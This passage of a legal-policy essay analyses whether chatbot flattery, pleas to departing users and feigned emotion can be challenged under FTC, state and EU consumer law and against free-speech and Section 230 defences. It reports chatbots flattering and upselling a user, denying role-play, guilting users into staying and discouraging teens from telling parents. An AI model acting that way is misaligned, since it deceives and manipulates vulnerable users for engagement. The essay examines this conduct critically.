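| Cost rises to $50,000 a case | $50 |
| No excess harm | $0 |

The size of the benefit can change the answer just as easily. If the average user would pay an extra $1 a month for the flattering version after learning how it differs, the benefit is $12 a year and the company wins the original example. It loses if they would pay only ten cents a month, or $1.20 a year. If the remedy also costs $3 per user in testing and false alarms, the flattery needs to be worth only $7 a year to the average user for the company to win.

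The Apple case shows how much the result can depend on one input. Wright estimated that 0.08 per cent of customers had suffered unauthorised charges, and calculated that a notice would be worthwhile only if it cost other customers less than a penny per transaction. Ohlhausen pointed out that Wright got that percentage by dividing the value of children's purchases, which cost at most $99 each, by sales of devices that cost hundreds of dollars. Dividing by app sales instead gave 4.6 per cent and raised the break-even point to 58 cents.

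It is easy to make the same mistake with chatbot statistics. The rate of one in 1,300 from the study of Claude is per conversation, not per user, and one person may have hundreds of conversations a year. It also measures a risk of distorted beliefs, not actual injuries, so it cannot be used directly in the formula.

For flattery, the excess rate of severe harm is the unknown most likely to decide the result. Medical bills and lost wages help estimate the cost of each case, and experiments could measure what users would pay. But the excess rate could be zero, or even negative if flattery comforts more people than it harms, and average results are not enough to determine it. HMP Global Learning Network's *US Study Finds No Link Between AI Use and Depression* describes a 2026 analysis that used survey data to imitate a clinical trial. The analysis found no evidence that regular AI use causes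 depressive symptoms, but it could not rule out substantial effects in a very small group of people, which could be as small as one user in a thousand.

Measuring such a rare effect would take a very large trial. If 0.5 per cent of users would have a severe episode in a given year anyway, researchers would need about 86,000 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 0.6 per cent. No academic team has run a chatbot trial that large. A company with hundreds of millions of users could run one, but deliberately exposing people to a suspected danger would raise ethical objections. Comparing past users who happened to receive different versions of a model would avoid that problem.

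A 1993 Senate report, which Ohlhausen quotes, says calculating costs and benefits in numbers will often be unnecessary and may be impossible, though the FTC must gather the evidence that is reasonably available. An agency could therefore win without knowing the exact rate, but it would need some evidence that the rate is above zero and that the harm exceeds what users gain.

The calculation is much easier for pleas to departing users, because the benefit is close to nothing. In the farewell experiment, most people who kept talking after such a plea said again that they wanted to leave. A generous estimate is that the pleas are worth one cent a year to the average user. If each severe case is valued at $10,000, more than one extra case per million users would outweigh that benefit, but no trial could detect so small an increase. A regulator would do better to look for a less severe but more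 common injury. If the pleas led just 2 per cent of users to buy a $5 upgrade they did not want, the average loss would be ten cents, ten times the benefit, and the company's billing records could help prove the loss.

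## Suits and statutes under state and European law

Federal law requires a regulator to weigh injury against benefits, but state law may not. Every state has a statute against unfair or deceptive business practices, which its attorney general usually enforces. Many states copied their wording from Section 5, but the three conditions that Congress wrote into § 45(n) in 1994 bind only the FTC. Courts in some states still apply the factors that the FTC adopted for cigarette advertising in 1964, so a practice can be unfair there because it is oppressive. Other states forbid "unconscionable" conduct, which roughly means taking gross advantage of people who cannot protect themselves.

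The five states in the table have all sued OpenAI or Character.AI.

| State | What its consumer law forbids | What a charge of flattery would need |
|---|---|---|
| Iowa | Practices that cause substantial, unavoidable injury which benefits do not outweigh | Nearly the same proof as an FTC case |
| Montana | Practices that offend public policy and are immoral, oppressive or substantially injurious | A public policy against the conduct, but not necessarily a weighing of benefits |
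| Florida | Unfair, deceptive or unconscionable practices; courts have defined "unfair" in both the old and the modern way | Depends on which definition the judge applies |
| Kansas | Deceptive or unconscionable practices | A misleading statement, or advantage taken of users who could not protect themselves |
| Kentucky | Unfair or deceptive practices, but the statute says "unfair" means "unconscionable" | Much the same as in Kansas |

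The companion chatbot in the earlier example sides with its user against her sister and pleads with her every night to stay. A court in Iowa would ask how much the estrangement harmed her, whether she could have avoided that harm and what she gained from the conversations. A court in Montana could ask whether it is oppressive to exploit a lonely person's guilt. With the same chat logs as evidence, a state might therefore win in Montana and lose in Iowa.

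### Florida's complaint against OpenAI

Florida is relying on both the old and the modern standards. It sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a state court in Highlands County on 1 June 2026. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* describes a ten-count suit that includes claims of negligence, public nuisance and fraudulent misrepresentation. The first four counts rest on Florida's consumer protection statute.

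| Count | Legal ground | Main conduct alleged |
|---|---|---|
| I | Unfair and immoral practices | Compulsive-use features, feigned human emotion, missing warnings, poor testing, weak age checks |
| II | Unconscionable practices | The same conduct, plus take-it-or-leave-it terms of use |
| III | Deceptive practices | False claims about safety, ability and testing; posing as human through first-person and emotional language |
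| IV | Unfair practices | Collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent |

Florida's complaint lists ten practices under Count I, and two of them concern emotional design. Florida alleges that OpenAI offers a product with "features that promote compulsive, prolonged, and unhealthy use" and that the product "falsely represents itself as having human emotions and characteristics" to earn users' trust and keep them engaged.

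The state quotes a 2003 Florida Supreme Court decision to show that these practices are unfair. Under that decision, a practice is unfair if it goes against settled public policy and is "immoral, unethical, oppressive, unscrupulous or substantially injurious to consumers". Because of the word "or", a practice that goes against public policy and is oppressive could be unfair even if the injury cannot be quantified. The complaint asserts that OpenAI's conduct also meets the three-part test, as a Florida appeals court stated it in 2014.

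OpenAI can argue that Florida should follow the FTC in dropping the older factors, because Florida's statute tells courts to give "great weight" to the FTC's interpretations of Section 5. The state can reply that a trial judge has to follow the Florida Supreme Court. Even under the older standard, Florida would need to identify an established public policy against what OpenAI did. Federal law gives it a clear one on data collection by restricting the collection of young children's data, but the state would have more trouble finding a policy against a chatbot agreeing too readily with adults.

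Florida says little in its complaint about the two harder conditions of the modern test. It argues that people cannot reasonably avoid the harm because OpenAI makes no effort to tell them about it. OpenAI will point to its public admission in 2025 that GPT-4o flattered users. Florida also weighs the dangers against "any benefits of ChatGPT use", which include the benefits of the whole product. Wright made the same comparison in the Apple case, and it favours the company. Florida would do better to count only what users gain from the feigned emotion.

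Sycophancy is not one of the ten practices, but the complaint discusses it at length in the factual allegations and calls it a feature "designed to manipulate users into deeper and deeper conversations". The state would probably present it as one of the features that promote compulsive use. OpenAI says the flattery was a side effect of training that its tests missed. Florida can prove a violation without showing that OpenAI intended the flattery, but it can collect penalties only for wilful violations. The statute allows up to $10,000 for each violation where the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. The doubts of OpenAI's own testers before the April 2025 update would help the state show wilfulness.

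The complaint's best example of flattery causing a loss is Allan Brooks, who had not finished high school. According to the complaint, ChatGPT told Brooks that his musings about mathematics had "pierced the veil" and that he was close to a great discovery. It said he would need a paid subscription to work out the theory fully, and he bought one immediately. When he asked whether it was role-playing, it said no. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later found from the logs that ChatGPT had agreed with Brooks in 86 per cent of its messages and flattered him in 91 per cent. A regulator needs cases like this, in which flattery leads to a worthless purchase. But Brooks lives in Canada, so Florida will need to find residents with similar stories.

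Some of the other evidence is weaker than the complaint suggests. The complaint presents the Drexel study of teenagers' Reddit posts as evidence of attachment to "AI such as ChatGPT", although the posts were about Character.AI. It cites the link that Fang and colleagues found between heavy use and loneliness without mentioning that it is only a correlation. It also alleges that OpenAI brought forward GPT-4o's launch to beat Google and tested the model for a week instead of months. That launch was in May 2024, nearly a year before the update that made the model notoriously sycophantic, so a rushed launch may show carelessness but does not explain the later sycophancy.

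Count II has a different problem, which is that some of its allegations are about the product rather than the contract. According to the complaint, a contract is unconscionable under Florida law only if one party had no meaningful choice and the terms unreasonably favour the other. The state alleges that users had no meaningful choice because ChatGPT's terms are take-it-or-leave-it. To show that the terms unreasonably favour OpenAI, it alleges that the company misled people about safety and left out safeguards. A judge may think the allegations about safety belong under the other counts.

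In Count III, the state also charges the imitation of human feeling as deception. On this count it would not have to weigh benefits, but it would have to show that ChatGPT's use of "I" and emotional language is likely to mislead a reasonable person. To address the objection that many users know they are talking to a machine, the state suggests in its complaint that some of them still believe the machine is aware. That may be true, but the state will need evidence of how many users believe it.

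No court has ruled on any of this. Florida's case against OpenAI moved to federal court over the summer, before Judge Aileen Cannon (Breckenridge, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*). Florida had stated in its complaint that it was making no federal claims, and it asked for the case to be returned to state court. A federal judge sent it back in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). That decision was about which court should hear the case, not whether ChatGPT's design is unfair.

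Two weeks later, Florida asked the state court for a temporary injunction. Most of the coverage concerned its request to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that the motion also objects to ChatGPT's first-person language and asks the court to stop the chatbot from prolonging conversations to keep users engaged. The experiments on farewells support some version of the request about prolonging conversations. There is much less evidence against first-person language, since no trial described here tested a chatbot whose only change was to avoid the word "I". The court does not appear to have ruled on the motion.

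### The attorneys general's letter and Kentucky's suit

The states warned the industry before they began to sue. In August 2025, 44 attorneys general wrote to leading AI companies about chatbots that engaged in sexualised conversations with minors, normalised eating disorders and encouraged violence and drug use. In a second letter in December 2025, 42 attorneys general demanded safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs" and warned of possible civil and criminal liability, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). They treated excessive agreement as a danger in itself, whatever the subject, whereas the August letter was mostly about what chatbots discussed.

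Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Massachusetts and West Virginia led the December letter. *Attorney General Brenna Bird Continues Fight to Protect Children*, from the Iowa Attorney General's Office, also lists Florida and Kentucky as signatories. Five of the eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 signed the letter, but Arizona, Kansas and Nebraska did not.

The letter is useful as evidence of notice, though an attorney general's opinion that flattery is unlawful has no legal force. A company that received the letter would find it hard to claim in 2026 that it had no reason to think sycophancy might be a consumer protection problem. In Florida, such notice is relevant to whether a violation was wilful.

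Kentucky sued Character.AI a few weeks after the letter, partly for deception. The state alleges that the company told parents and children the app was safe for minors, left labels such as "psychologist" and "doctor" on its characters, and did not disclose that a chatbot might assure a child it was real.

Kentucky's other allegations are about design, and they fit unfairness better. The complaint describes chatbots "intentionally modeled to simulate friendship, empathy, and trust" and age checks that children could easily get around. In one case it cites, a girl mentioned intending to kill herself more than 50 times, and the company neither told her parents nor tried to connect her with help. Because Kentucky's statute equates "unfair" with "unconscionable", the state will probably need to show that the company exploited children's inexperience, not just that its product was harmful on balance.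 The girl's unanswered statements support that claim better than general allegations that the characters seemed human.

The state wants a permanent injunction, civil penalties and the company's profits from the alleged violations. A Bloomberg Government article by lawyers at O'Melveny describes the case as a template for other states. No court appears to have decided the case on the merits, and Character.AI's bankruptcy makes a full trial of the theory against the company less likely.

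### The eight suits of October 2026

The eight states that sued OpenAI on 14 October mostly allege deception. Their main charge, according to Bernard and Hendrix, is that the company claimed its products were safe when they were harmful. The states also allege that OpenAI falsely described ChatGPT as trustworthy and reliable. Other claims concern children's data, which Montana pursues under its privacy law, and Iowa has a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

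Sycophancy is secondary in the states' case. They cite it, along with the models' imitation of human emotion, as evidence that OpenAI set out to manipulate users, increase engagement and build dependence. If a judge accepted only the safety claims, the states could win without any court deciding whether sycophancy is unfair. OpenAI might then correct its advertising without changing the model.

A few of the allegations would support an unfairness theory if the states developed them. Arizona says that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling parents, friends or the authorities, according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026). This allegation, like a similar one against Character.AI in Minnesota, would help explain why parents could not avoid the harm. Iowa says that ChatGPT pretends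 to be compassionate while preying on vulnerable people. That is close to what the older standard calls oppressive, but Iowa's statute uses something like the modern test, so the state would have to prove an injury that users could not avoid.

The suits share lawyers and long identical passages. Including Florida's case, nine state courts will consider much the same facts under different statutes, so OpenAI could win some cases and lose others even if every judge rules correctly. A loss in one state could still push the company to change ChatGPT everywhere, since it would be awkward to run a more flattering model in some states than in others.

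Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, and Arizona's is a Democrat. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* describes a "notable partisan cast." Concern about sycophancy is broader than the list of plaintiffs suggests. Two of the four states that led the December letter had Democratic attorneys general, and 42 attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI in June over matters including engagement and sycophancy, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*.

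OpenAI responded that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack. It pointed to parental controls, break reminders and ChatGPT for Teens, a set of features introduced in August 2026. It said that no system can be perfect and that it wants rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". According to Levy, the company added that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on it.

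The average is a fair answer to a claim that ChatGPT is compulsive for teenagers in general, but it is much weaker evidence about a vulnerable minority. If 1 per cent of teenage users spent five hours a day talking to ChatGPT, they would add only three minutes to the average. The figure could therefore stay below 15 minutes even if thousands of teenagers were in serious trouble. OpenAI could address this by publishing how use varies, including how many teenagers spend more than two or three hours a day with the chatbot.

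When the Iowa Attorney General's Office asked for permission to hire outside lawyers on a contingency fee, it described the potential claims against OpenAI as "novel and complex" and said no court had decided such claims. None of the eight cases appears to have produced a ruling on the merits yet.

### What the Meta cases show about engagement design

Social media cases are the closest thing to a trial of engagement design. In March 2026, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to pay $375 million. The jury found that Meta had misrepresented the platforms' safety and exposed young users to sexual exploitation and harm to their mental health, according to MediaPost's *Meta Found Liable For Violating New Mexico Consumer Protection Law* (2026).

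In August, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ordered Meta to change its products and pay another $567 million, bringing the total to $942 million. The money includes $420 million for treating young people. Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026) reports that Meta must reduce addictive features, improve its age checks and limit the hours that people under 17 can spend on its platforms. It must also limit how its chatbots interact with children. Meta said it would appeal.

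The ruling is encouraging for a state that wants to challenge a chatbot's design, because the judge was willing to order changes to the product as well as the advertising. But it is not a finding that engagement design fails the three-part test. New Mexico's statute defines an "unfair or deceptive" practice mainly as a false or misleading statement, and separately bans unconscionable conduct. The design changes came from the second phase of the trial, which concerned public nuisance, a doctrine about harm to the community. The case also combined addictive features with sexual exploitation, so it is impossible to tell how a case about addictive features alone would have ended.

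Harm should also be easier to trace to a chatbot's maker than to a social media company, because much of the danger on social media, as on *Fortnite*, comes from other users. But states had years of internal documents and research about Instagram before they went to trial, and the evidence on chatbots is much newer.

Later in August, Meta settled with nearly every state for $18 billion and agreed to stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram. According to Levy, the settlement ended a trial over teenagers' addiction to social media. It equals more than three months of Meta's 2025 profit of about $60 billion, while the $942 million New Mexico judgment equals less than a week's. Meta then urged its competitors, which were not bound by the settlement, to adopt similar measures.

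Settlements like this one change what companies do without changing the law. No judge decided whether infinite scrolling or constant notifications are unfair, and OpenAI can argue that Meta paid to end a dispute about a different kind of product. But the states now have a practical model for chatbot cases, in which a coalition sues in many courts at once and uses the combined risk to negotiate design changes.

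### Statutes that ban named conduct

When a legislature makes certain conduct unlawful, regulators can skip the balancing and need only prove that the company did it. Several states have passed such laws for companion chatbots, but most of the duties they impose concern disclosure and suicide prevention rather than flattery.

California's SB 243 took effect in January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, a definition that might include a general assistant. The operator must say that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could think it was human, and must have a procedure for responding to suicidal users. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for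 their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

An earlier version of the bill would have required operators to take reasonable steps to prevent chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals or encouraging greater use, but legislators removed that provision before the bill passed. As enacted, the law would not stop a chatbot from telling an adult who says goodbye that it needs them, as long as it had made the required disclosures.

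New York's companion law, in force since November 2025, protects users of all ages. Operators must tell users at the start of a conversation, and at least every three hours in a long one, that they are not talking to a human. They must also have a procedure for detecting and responding to signs of suicidal thoughts. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. An investigator can easily prove a breach of the reminder rule by opening the app and waiting. But the earlier evidence suggests that a reminder does little for someone who already knows the chatbot is a machine. Connecticut's SB 5 also includes rules for companion chatbots.

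Washington State's House Bill 2225, which becomes effective in January 2027, comes much closer to the behaviours that De Freitas and colleagues measured. It requires operators to take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" when they know that a user is a minor or when they aim the product at minors. The techniques include:

- excessive praise meant to foster attachment or prolong use
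- simulated loneliness, guilt or distress when a user tries to leave
- encouragement to keep things from parents
- appeals to spend money in order to maintain the relationship.

A violation also counts as a violation of the state's consumer protection act.

In the audit, PolyBuzz pleaded with users after 59 per cent of their goodbyes. To act against such an app under the FTC's test, a regulator would still have to prove all three conditions. Under Washington's law, if the users were minors, the same audit would provide most of the evidence needed. The company could still argue that it had taken reasonable measures, but that would be hard to defend with a rate that high.

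Even under this statute, flattery remains harder to prove than a guilt-laden farewell, which an investigator can recognise from the transcript. The investigator must show that the praise was excessive and meant to create attachment or prolong use. The unfairness test does not require proof of purpose, so a company whose model became flattering by accident would have a better defence under Washington's statute than under Section 5, at least until it learned of the problem and left it in place.

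Skipping the balancing also has drawbacks. The Washington law treats prompting a minor to come back for emotional support as a manipulative technique. That makes sense for a companion app that earns more when lonely teenagers return. But a mental health app might send a similar message because a daily exercise helps with anxiety, and a court applying the unfairness test could weigh that benefit, while a fixed list leaves less room for it. The list also protects only minors, so a 19-year-old who receives the same message would have to rely on general consumer law.

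### The European rules

Under the European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, a practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence and is likely to materially distort the average consumer's economic behaviour. The directive does not require proof of injury. Where a practice foreseeably affects a group that is vulnerable because of age, infirmity or credulity, the test is its effect on an average member of that group. This would help a regulator acting for lonely or very young users, if the regulator could show that they were a clearly identifiable group.

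The directive covers decisions about buying and using a product. The European Commission's 2021 guidance, which does not bind courts, extends this to decisions to keep using an online service, so the directive might cover a chatbot's plea that keeps someone chatting even if they never pay. The directive also bans some practices outright, including telling consumers that the trader's job is at risk if they do not buy. A chatbot that says "I need you" makes a similar appeal to guilt, but the ban's wording does not cover it.

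Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits AI systems that use "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" to distort people's behaviour. The technique must appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company could argue that flattery which emerged from training was not purposeful. A separate ban on exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation does not include the word "purposefully", so it may suit a case about children better. It still requires significant harm, so it raises many of the same problems of proof as an American case.

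The Commission has also been preparing a Digital Fairness Act, which would address dark patterns and addictive design. It consulted the public in 2025 and scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states' governments would then have to agree on a text, so the act imposes no duties on chatbot companies yet.

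## Free speech, immunity and the limits of FTC power

American regulators, unlike European ones, must contend with the First Amendment, which bars government from "abridging the freedom of speech". A chatbot's product is mostly words, so a company accused of unfair flattery will argue that the case punishes speech. It may also claim immunity for content it did not write, or argue that it had no notice that flattery was unlawful. Under its own statute, the FTC could prove all three conditions of the unfairness test and still be unable to get users their money back.

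### The speech ruling in *Garcia*

The best-known ruling on whether a chatbot's words are speech came in Megan Garcia's suit against Character.AI over her son's death. The company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that courts had "consistently applied the First Amendment" to throw out claims over allegedly harmful speech, including speech blamed for a child's suicide, according to a passage quoted by AEI, a Washington think tank.

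On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway ruled that Character.AI could rely on its users' right to receive speech, much as the Supreme Court once let a beer seller defend its customers' rights. But she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage of the case that the chatbot's output was speech. Character.AI had compared its characters with those in video games, which the First Amendment protects, without explaining which similarities mattered. Conway focused on whether the output expresses anything. She cited a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether any human being makes an expressive choice when a platform leaves its decisions to a language model.

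Conway allowed the product liability claims to proceed where they concerned defects in the app, such as missing age checks, but not where they concerned the ideas its characters expressed. She also allowed the claim under Florida's consumer protection statute to proceed, because Garcia had alleged that characters insisted they were real people and that some posed as mental health professionals.

Conway's order left open whether the First Amendment covers chatbots, and the case settled before any appeals court answered that question. The law professor Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, objected that speech means stringing words together, and that the only sensible question for the court was who was speaking. FIRE (2025), a free-speech group that supported an appeal, complained that Conway had presumed the output was not expressive. TLPC, a law clinic at the University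 of Colorado, argued instead that a language model has no intentions and so expresses nothing.

The clinic's argument overlooks readers' rights, which apply even if a model has no intentions. *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026), filed by those two digital-rights groups and a third, EFF, cites Supreme Court decisions that protect people's right to receive information whatever its source. A regulator should therefore expect a court to treat a chatbot's words as speech, and should choose a charge that can succeed even if the court does.

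Later rulings have not settled the matter. In July 2026 a Delaware judge, Meghan Adams, let the activist Robby Starbuck proceed with a suit against Google over false accusations by its Bard chatbot, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). Adams applied ordinary defamation law and put off the novel questions. OpenAI won a defamation case in Georgia in 2025, partly because ChatGPT had warned its user that it could be wrong. Neither case offers much guidance on flattery, because flattery is seldom defamatory. Suits over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University may test the matter more fully. According to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*, a victim's widow has asked a federal court to reject OpenAI's First Amendment defence.

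### Whether a rule against flattery is about content

Courts apply their strictest test to laws that restrict speech because of its message. The government must show that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means, and it usually loses. Courts are more lenient when a law regulates conduct and affects speech only incidentally, or when the speech is advertising, which gets no protection if it is misleading.

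A charge that a chatbot endorsed the wrong opinions would almost certainly fail. In *Chiles v. Salazar*, decided in March 2026, the Supreme Court held that Colorado had regulated speech based on viewpoint by restricting what licensed counsellors could say in talk therapy. Sayyed notes that a state's label for such a law does not determine whether it regulates speech. A chatbot company would argue that its chatbot's conversations deserve the same protection.

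Unlike Colorado's law, a rule against flattery would not favour one viewpoint. In the test of the two quarrelling sisters, a regulator would check only whether the chatbot's verdict changes with the person asking, not which sister it blames. But someone would still have to read the answers and decide whether the agreement was warranted, so a court could call the rule content-based and apply strict scrutiny, the most demanding test. In 2011 the Supreme Court applied that test and struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children. The state's studies showed a correlation with aggression, but the Court wanted proof that the games caused it. The experiments on flattery do show that it causes effects such as a reduced willingness to apologise, but few judges would consider such effects a compelling reason to restrict speech.

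ICLE, a law and economics research centre, argues that an unfairness case over misleading answers would treat speech as the injury. It relies on a 2012 decision in which the Supreme Court protected a man who had lied about winning the Medal of Honor. A regulator can reply that the injury is the lost savings or the hospital stay, not the words. This reply only partly works, because the words still cause the injury by persuading someone, and courts rarely hold publishers liable for persuasion. The regulator has a stronger case when money changes hands, because the main opinion in the 2012 case accepted that governments may restrict false claims made to obtain money.

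The risk therefore depends heavily on what the complaint challenges. No court has ruled on any of these charges, so the rankings in this table are judgments.

| Conduct charged | What the regulator has to examine | First Amendment risk |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsing particular opinions | The message of each answer | Very high |
| Agreeing without good reason | Whether answers to the same facts change with the asker | High |
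| Training on approval or return visits | Reward signals, test results and launch decisions | Moderate |
| Pleading after a goodbye | When the message appears and what it asks for | Moderate, and lower if it asks for money |
| Upgrade prompts at emotional moments | Trigger rules and billing records | Low |

Companies will say that training choices are editorial choices. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF point out that building a useful chatbot requires deciding how it should behave, so there is no neutral model for a regulator to restore. They compare these decisions to social media companies' selection and arrangement of posts, which the Supreme Court treated as expression in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024).

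However, the majority in *Moody* expressly did not address feeds that respond only to how users behave, without applying the company's own standards. Rewarding a chatbot for thumbs-up ratings is similar, because it favours whatever users seem to like. In April 2025 OpenAI disowned the resulting flattery within days, so it would struggle to call it a message it had wanted to express. This argument would be weaker against a company that published a considered case for a supportive chatbot and trained its model accordingly, or if the regulator proved the violation mainly by objecting to what the model said.

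A chatbot's pleas for a departing user to stay are easier to regulate because the user has already asked to stop. In 1970 the Supreme Court upheld a law that let householders refuse mail from particular advertisers, reasoning that nobody has a right to press even good ideas on an unwilling recipient. A company cannot easily invoke its users' right to hear a message when those users were trying to leave. The comparison is imperfect because a chatbot user can close the app, and one "please stay" is a small imposition.

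Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026) stress in *Comments of TechFreedom* that the Supreme Court requires more than an economic motive before it treats speech as commercial. A plea such as "I need you" may therefore have full First Amendment protection even if the company profits from it, while "upgrade so we can keep talking" is a sales pitch. Even the FTC's critics would let it regulate sales pitches. Szóka and colleagues accept that product advice shaped by a hidden financial interest may be deceptive, and the three digital-rights groups say the agency keeps "ample authority" over billing and marketing.

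Required warnings raise a smaller problem. The government can require businesses to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information. A notice that a model tends to agree with users would probably qualify if tests supported it, but one that made the company call its own product manipulative probably would not.

### Addictive feeds and age checks

Courts disagree about whether designing for engagement is expression. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, refused to block most of a California law that restricts personalised "addictive feeds" for minors. It did block a provision on displaying like counts, which it considered a restriction on content. The ruling favours charges about how a system selects content over charges about the content itself.

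An Illinois ruling that Goldman discusses, *Angelilli v. Activision*, points the other way. The court rejected claims that the gaming platform Roblox had addicted its users, reasoning that "addictive" was just another way of saying that the platform's interactive features were engaging. Goldman also considers the line between an app's design and its content illusory, because nobody can describe the defect without describing what the app does. This objection has some force against a charge of general engagement optimisation, but less against a charge about an upgrade prompt, because an investigator can establish when the prompt appears without evaluating any idea.

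The law on online age checks has changed since Goldman wrote that the First Amendment categorically forbids the government to require them. In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornographic websites verify visitors' ages. In August it let Mississippi enforce an age-check law for social media during a legal challenge, although Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional. A regulator could rely on the Texas decision to keep children out of sexual role-play with chatbots. Its legal case would be weaker if it demanded identification from every adult who wanted ordinary conversation.

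### Section 230 and text the company's model writes

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information "provided by another information content provider". If someone posts a lie on a forum, the victim can generally sue the author but not the forum. The statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information.

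That definition gives a chatbot company a weak defence, because the company's own model composes the reply. A user who asks whether a plan is sensible has not written the answer "this is genius", although the company can argue that the model was trained on other people's writing and responds to the user's prompt. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated text goes beyond selecting other people's content and would fall outside the immunity, but his remark was not a ruling.

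The FTC has overcome a Section 230 defence in an unfairness case. Accusearch ran a website that sold confidential telephone records, which it obtained through outside researchers. In 2009 a federal appeals court held that Section 230 did not protect the company, because it had helped to develop the unlawful content by seeking it out and paying for it. A chatbot company contributes more directly to the content, because its own product generates the text.

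The defence is stronger for parts of the product where another person provided the text, as when a chatbot reproduces a web page or a user writes a character's opening line. The Character.AI user who created a character from a book supplied some of its personality, and the company could argue that the character's threat of suicide came from what the user supplied. It could not make that argument about a notification that its own system sent to win a user back.

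The two defences also conflict, because the more a company claims its chatbot's answers as its own protected expression, the harder it is to attribute them to somebody else. A federal appeals court used this reasoning against TikTok in 2024, holding that the platform's recommendations were its own speech and therefore outside Section 230. Goldman suggests that Character.AI relied on its users' right to listen partly to avoid saying who was speaking. OpenAI has invoked Section 230 in the Raine case, but no court appears to have held that the section covers text generated by a company's own model.

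### Fair notice

Due process requires that a business be able to tell what the law forbids. The statute does not mention flattery, and the FTC has never brought a case over it, so a company could plausibly argue it had no warning.

Wyndham, the hotel company that hackers attacked three times, made a similar argument about data security. Judge Thomas Ambro replied that Wyndham was not entitled to know in advance exactly which security measures the FTC required, as long as it could reasonably foresee a court finding its conduct unfair under the statutory test. The FTC had also published security advice and filed complaints over similar failures, which made Wyndham's claim of surprise less believable.

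The FTC has less to cite against a chatbot company. In May 2023 an FTC staff blog post, *The Luring Test*, warned that using generative AI to manipulate people into acting against their own interests could be unfair or deceptive. Staff posts do not bind the agency, but this one shows that the idea was circulating two years before the GPT-4o update.

The date of the conduct should matter a great deal. A case about flattery in early 2025 would have to rest mainly on the statute's general wording, but by 2026 OpenAI's public admission and the attorneys general's letter on sycophancy had given companies some warning. It also matters how precisely the conduct can be defined. Any product team can tell whether its chatbot begs people not to leave, but reasonable people disagree about when encouragement becomes flattery. The FTC could reduce this problem by publishing a test for unwarranted agreement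 before suing over it.

### Rules and refunds

The FTC could give companies clearer notice by making a rule, but Congress has made the process slow. Before it can ban an unfair practice across an industry, the agency must have reason to believe the practice is prevalent, publish an advance notice and then a proposal, and offer an informal hearing. A court can set the rule aside if substantial evidence does not support it.

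The "click to cancel" rule, which would have made subscriptions easier to end, shows how FTC rulemaking can fail. The agency began work on it in 2019 and adopted it in 2024. In July 2025, days before the rule's main requirements took effect, a federal appeals court struck it down because the FTC had skipped a preliminary economic analysis required for rules costing more than $100 million a year. A rule on chatbots would be harder to write because the effects of their design are more disputed than those of a cancellation button.

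Since the fight over children's television, Congress has also barred the FTC from issuing a rule that treats children's advertising as unfair in the original proceeding or any "substantially similar" one. This would probably not prevent a rule against guilt-laden farewells, which are not advertisements in the usual sense. A rule against upgrade prompts aimed at children would be more vulnerable. The restriction does not apply to individual cases, such as the one the FTC brought over Joe Camel in 1997.

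The FTC now recovers less money from individual cases. For decades it went straight to federal court under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act and obtained refunds as well as injunctions. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously held that Section 13(b) does not authorise monetary awards like the $1.27 billion a lower court had ordered a payday lender to pay.

If manipulative pleas led 400,000 people to buy a $5 upgrade, a judge acting under Section 13(b) could stop the pleas but could not make the company return the $2 million. To recover the money, the FTC would normally have to win an administrative order first, then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was "dishonest or fraudulent". Inventing an emergency to sell upgrades might meet that standard, but carelessly training a flattering model probably would not, even if the practice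 was unfair. The FTC also cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5 itself.

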